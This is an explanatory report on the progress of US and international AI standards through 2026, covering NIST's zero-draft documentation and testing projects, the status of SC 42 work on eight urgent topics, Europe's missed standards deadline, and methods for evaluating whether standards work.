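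The White House had used similar language in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated version of the Action Plan by the Washington think tank CNAS, includes the opening claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards".

The Action Plan also tells the State and Commerce Departments to use the US position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. Both departments therefore now have instructions to do some of the diplomacy that NIST recommended, though for a more combative purpose. The White House also asks NIST to bring people together to speed up the development of national AI standards in fields such as health care and energy. That departs from the 2024 plan's preference for international standards, though a national standard can later serve as a draft for an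 international one.

The institute's main international partnership has also changed its name. The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members can compare ways of testing the same model, and a committee would need that kind of groundwork before it wrote a measurement standard. The network is not an SDO, so it cannot approve a standard itself. The new name suits the plan because most of the plan's other urgent topics depend on measurement.

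### Standards from outside the SDOs

A different route opened on 29 September 2026, when Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

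The White House then launched a Super Intelligence Force to put the accord into practice. In *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Daws (2026) writes that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Daws was covering priorities that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations had set out for the force, so this may be a proposal rather than settled policy.

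American stockbrokers already have a body of this kind, FINRA, which writes rules for its members and can fine those who break them. An AI version could move faster than SC 42, because a handful of companies can agree sooner than delegates from dozens of countries. It could also punish its members, whereas SDOs generally can't punish a company for ignoring a voluntary standard.

However, the new body would fit poorly with the open, international process that NIST wanted. If the largest developers wrote the rules for themselves, foreign governments would have little reason to adopt them. ISO/IEC 42001 also already covers some of the same subjects, including internal audits and the duties of senior managers. The new body could avoid duplication by starting from that standard and submitting its additions to a standards developing organization.

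### Which actions still have an owner

NIST is best placed to carry out the actions that its own staff can do. It can still consult companies, coordinate with other agencies and send experts to committees. It has also been drafting preliminary texts for standards organizations to take up. CAISI gives NIST a second group of staff whose duties include standards.

The State and Commerce Departments are still responsible for the diplomatic actions, and the Action Plan gives them a reason to pursue some of those actions. They will probably find it easier to agree on principles with close allies than to bring in countries that have had little part in standards work. The State Department is least able to support participants from those countries, because it inherited that task after the administration had cut much of the money for it.

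The other agencies are listed beside actions but have little further obligation to carry them out. The DHS and the FDA can still give staff more time for standards work, and the NSF can still direct research grants towards the priority topics, but they no longer have to prepare for a report to the President.

Congress could strengthen some of these duties. In April 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill that would direct NIST and the State Department to help American companies and federal agencies take part in international standards work, according to a congress.wiki summary (2025). Agencies would have to report their participation through a shared system, and a public website would list current standards projects and explain how to join them. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Blackburn introduced it, and it had gone no further by December 2025.

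## Have the urgent topics become standards?

In March 2026, 20 months after publishing the plan, NIST still presented its three tiers as the priority topics for AI standards. Progress on the eight urgent topics has been uneven. By June 2026, SC 42 had published standards on data quality, risk management and transparency, along with an overview of AI testing. It had barely begun work on red-teaming and incident reporting, and had not finished updating its terminology standard to cover generative AI. NIST has tried to speed up the process by drafting two standards itself, but by August 2026 neither was ready to submit to a standards body.

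### The zero drafts project

NIST began the project in March 2025 because people kept saying that AI standards take too long to write and need a wider range of expertise than standards committees usually have. Solving both problems at once is hard because consulting more people normally takes longer.

NIST's solution is to do much of the consultation before the formal process starts. It chooses a topic, publishes an outline, and collects comments. It then writes a full draft of the standard, revises it after more comments, and submits it to a standards development organization (SDO) as a proposal. A nurse or a small company can influence the text by sending an email, without spending years on a committee. The SDO's members can still change any part of the text.

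NIST proposed four topics for the pilot, all of which fall under the plan's urgent topics. After hearing from stakeholders, it chose testing and the documentation of datasets and models. If it extends the pilot, it may return to the other two, which are concepts and terms for describing AI systems, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content.

NIST intends to submit both drafts to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose each one as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. NIST expects to contribute heavily after that, but it will have no special authority over the text and does not plan to maintain its own version.

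### The documentation draft

The project's first full draft, NIST AI 300-1, came out in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). In it, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, provide one template for datasets and another for models. The model template has eight fields:

- what identifies the model
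- its intended use
- usage rights and restrictions
- its design
- how the developer trained it
- how well it performed in evaluations
- maintenance and monitoring after release
- the developer's governance practices

The dataset template is similar, but has one field on what the data contain and where they came from instead of the fields on design and training. Buyers could find the test results in the same place in each document, as long as the developers published them.

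The urgent topics might not have become standards. Only the identifying field is compulsory in the basic templates. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend the governance field in both templates and the field on contents and origins in the dataset template. The other fields are optional. A developer could therefore conform to the basic model template by identifying the model without disclosing how it performs. Developers who publish test results have to put them in the evaluation field, so the draft does more to make disclosures comparable than to increase them.

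The draft also has more detailed default profiles, which add subfields and make more of the information compulsory, though they still only recommend including a model's evaluation results. They require a risk analysis if people have publicly documented harm from a dataset or a similar one, but only recommend an analysis if the harm came from a model. It isn't obvious why the duty should be weaker for models, which are what most people use. An organisation that certifies documentation could make the recommended fields compulsory under its own scheme.

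Light requirements have advantages. Organisations of very different sizes would use the templates, and too much detail can expose personal data, help attackers or reveal trade secrets. In comments on an earlier outline, the software industry association BSA (2025) asked NIST to protect proprietary information and adopt a tiered approach to documentation. The July draft tells developers to leave proprietary information out of public documents, which should meet much of the first request.

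### Why the draft leaves out whole systems

The model documentation templates cover a model's architecture and parameters, but not the other software around it. For a chatbot, they leave out the interface, any connected tools, and any filter the company adds to block dangerous answers.

The September 2025 outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets*, had already excluded whole systems because system documentation was less studied and practised. In the July draft, Amironesei and Dunietz add that they found no principled way to include some surrounding components and exclude others.

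The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected to this in its comments on the 2025 outline. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and asked NIST to commit to future work on the subject.

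CDT is right about the risk, because a model that is safe on its own can become dangerous when a company connects it to a bank account, and a good filter can make a weak model safer. But a few research frameworks are not an established practice, and NIST started the project to work on topics mature enough for standards. In the draft, NIST leaves system documentation to future work and invites suggestions for widening the scope, but doesn't commit to a date or a project.

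The July draft did more to address CDT's other requests. CDT wanted documentation to distinguish between data for pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation, and the draft has fields for the stage at which a developer used each dataset. CDT also complained that the outline treated governance as out of scope, and governance is now one of the recommended fields.

### The testing draft

NIST's testing draft is further behind. NIST still had only an outline when it updated its project page in August 2026. It had asked for comments on that outline by September 2025. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) defines evaluation as finding out how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Testing is one method of evaluation, and it follows a strictly specified,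 repeatable procedure.

For example, a hospital might order a tool that finds wrist fractures in adults. Running the tool on a fixed set of adult X-rays and scoring its answers by a fixed method is a test, and a good score could verify that the tool meets the specification. The tool may still fail validation if half of the hospital's patients are children. Interviewing the doctors who use it would be evaluation but not a test.

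NIST wants the standard to define these terms but not to prescribe methods, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. It also warns that evaluators often cannot break a complex AI system into parts and check each one, and that many of their findings will be probabilities. The finished standard would therefore help an organisation plan its tests without specifying which test to run or what score is good enough, both of which performance-based standards would need to specify.

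NIST is also writing its own guidance on testing. Its draft AI 200-2, released in August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes another draft, on automated benchmark tests of language models. Neither draft is a consensus standard. Customised assessments may be harder to compare than shared ones, so AI 200-2 could help a hospital choose a tool, but two hospitals that used it might not be able to compare their results.

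It is too early to tell whether zero drafts save time. NIST took 16 months to get from announcing the project to its first full draft, and the formal process has not begun. Zero drafts will save time only if SC 42 agrees on the text faster than usual.

### Where the eight topics stand

An ISO project usually starts as an approved work item, then becomes a committee draft, an enquiry draft that national bodies vote on, and a final draft. Some projects skip stages. Technical specifications, which need less agreement than full international standards, follow a shorter process. The table shows the stages ISO listed for SC 42 in June 2026, unless it gives another date.

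| Urgent topic | Published | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | ISO/IEC 22989 | Amendment on generative AI: enquiry draft, voting closed |
| Measurement | Overview of AI testing (ISO/IEC 42119-2); treatment of unwanted bias | Verification and validation (42119-3): final draft. Red-teaming (42119-7): approved work item |
| Origins of digital content | None from SC 42 | Content credentials (ISO 22144), from another ISO committee: draft in 2025 |
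| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001; impact assessment (42005) | Risks of generative AI (25568): committee draft |
| Security and privacy | None from SC 42 specifically on these | Security of AI systems (27090), from SC 27: listed by NIST as a current project in March 2026. Removing identities from training data (25569): approved work item |
| Transparency | Taxonomy of transparency | Framework for describing models (25623): approved work item |
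| Training data | Six-part series on data quality | Overview of synthetic data (42103): committee draft |
| Incident response | None from SC 42 | Data elements for incident reports (25870): approved work item |

**Terminology** should have been one of the easier topics, since NIST considered the newer terms ready in 2024. National bodies finished voting on the generative AI amendment on 18 November 2025, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), but the amendment was still at that stage seven months later. A separate ISO/IEC record lists March 2027 as the publication date for the European version, more than two and a half years after NIST called the topic urgent.

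**Measurement** work has advanced most on general procedures. The verification project, now at the final-draft stage, has the same title as ISO/IEC TS 17847 and seems to be the same work under a new number. The red-teaming project is still at the start. Both are for technical specifications, as is an early project on assessing systems that answer text prompts with text.

The main candidate for a standard on **the origins of digital content** is a project based on Content Credentials, a metadata format from the industry coalition C2PA. The project fits NIST's view that metadata was closer to ready than watermarking or detection. NIST chose not to write a zero draft on synthetic content, but it runs a research challenge that tests AI generators against detectors.

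**Risk management** standards existed before the plan. The impact assessment standard adds a way to examine how a system could affect people, but like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals mainly with process. SC 42 is now writing more specific guidance on the risks of generative AI.

**Security** belongs largely to SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for information security, so the main security project is not on SC 42's list. NIST has drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which adds priorities for AI to its existing Cybersecurity Framework. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, agencies and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care. Guidance can therefore have some of a standard's practical force without an SDO's approval.

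**Transparency** has a published taxonomy, which can give people shared categories for what they disclose. NIST's templates would add a common format for the documents. The templates may overlap with SC 42's own project on describing models, although NIST says it adjusted its topics to limit such overlap. If SC 42 accepts the zero draft, it will probably have to decide how to divide the work between the draft and its existing project.

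**Training data** has the most complete set of standards. The series on data quality covers terms, measures, management, processes, governance and visualisation. None of the titles mentions whether owners allow or refuse the use of their data for training, which was one of the difficulties NIST identified in the plan.

SC 42 has produced the least on **incident response**. NIST edits the project on incident reports, which could let investigators compare failures at different companies. In its AI Action Plan, the White House also told NIST to help bring AI into standards and frameworks for incident response (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, May 2026). NIST organised a workshop to explore definitions and types of incident, so some basic concepts were still unsettled.

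In late 2026 CAISSI, NIST's centre for AI standards, published key practices for incident readiness and response in "super intelligence" training and evaluation, according to NIST's news items. This is government guidance rather than a standard. Its title also limits it to training and evaluation, so it is unlikely to help a hospital much if its diagnostic model fails in use.

SC 42 had 43 published documents in June 2026, up from 28 two years earlier. Some of the new ones, including the document on explainability and the requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, cover topics that NIST had put in its lower tiers. SC 42 has also published a document on the environmental sustainability of AI. Red-teaming, a top-tier topic, has not yet reached the committee draft stage.

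### Europe's missed deadline

The American plan set no deadline, but the European Commission asked its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the EU AI Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they announced measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

Companies in Europe had a stronger reason to want these standards, because following them gives a presumption of compliance with the law. That legal role also made the standards harder to draft, since the requirements have to be precise enough for a company to show that it meets them. SC 42 can publish an overview or a taxonomy with fewer consequences. The missed deadline suggests that dates in NIST's plan would not have been enough to produce standards on time, though they would have made delays easier to see.

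### How to find out whether a standard works

Publishing a standard does not show that it did any good. NIST's plan called for research on the effects of standards, and in January 2026 NIST published *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026; NIST GCR 26-069). The report starts with a "theory of change", an account of how an action should lead to its intended result. For a standard, the inputs include experts' time and earlier research, which the committee turns into a published text. If people adopt it, the outcomes may include fewer errors, which could promote innovation or trust.

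Lane illustrates the method with data integration, the combining of records from different sources. A hospital, a laboratory and an insurer may each identify the same patient differently. People can't compare every pair of records by hand when the files are large. Two files of 25 rows each produce 625 pairs, and two files of a million rows each produce a trillion. Organisations therefore use AI to match the records, and standards could help them choose suitable measures of its errors and report the results consistently.

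To work out what such a standard achieved, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose that hospitals adopting the standard reduce their wrong matches from 8 per 1,000 to 3 over a year. It would be tempting to credit the standard with preventing 5. But if similar hospitals that did not adopt it went from 8 to 5, perhaps because everyone's software improved, the estimated effect is smaller:

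(3 − 8) − (5 − 8) = −2

The standard would then have prevented 2 wrong matches per 1,000. Economists call this method "difference in differences". It works only if the two groups would have improved by the same amount without the standard. That assumption is doubtful when adoption is voluntary, because the hospitals that adopt a standard may be the ones already trying hardest to reduce errors.

Lane discusses this problem and several others. A company may use many standards at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one. Adoption is hard to measure, though researchers could survey possible users or check companies' published documents against a standard. A result from hospitals may not apply to schools. There may be too few comparable cases to evaluate a standard, and its benefits may take years to appear. Investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to produce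 a return, though Lane thinks AI might produce results sooner.

The larger limitation is that when Lane wrote the report, nobody had yet tried the approach on AI standards or any other standards. The examples are hypothetical, so they provide no evidence that any of the standards in the table has reduced errors or increased trust. Lane also writes that standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation", which assumes part of what an evaluation should test. Elsewhere, Lane acknowledges that standards can do harm, for example when governments use them to keep out foreign products.

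Ideally, researchers would start collecting data before a standard comes into use. They can still do this for NIST's documentation templates by recording how long buyers now take to compare models and how often they choose an unsuitable one. For ISO/IEC 42001, which companies could already adopt when NIST wrote the plan, they would have to use old records to reconstruct conditions before the standard.
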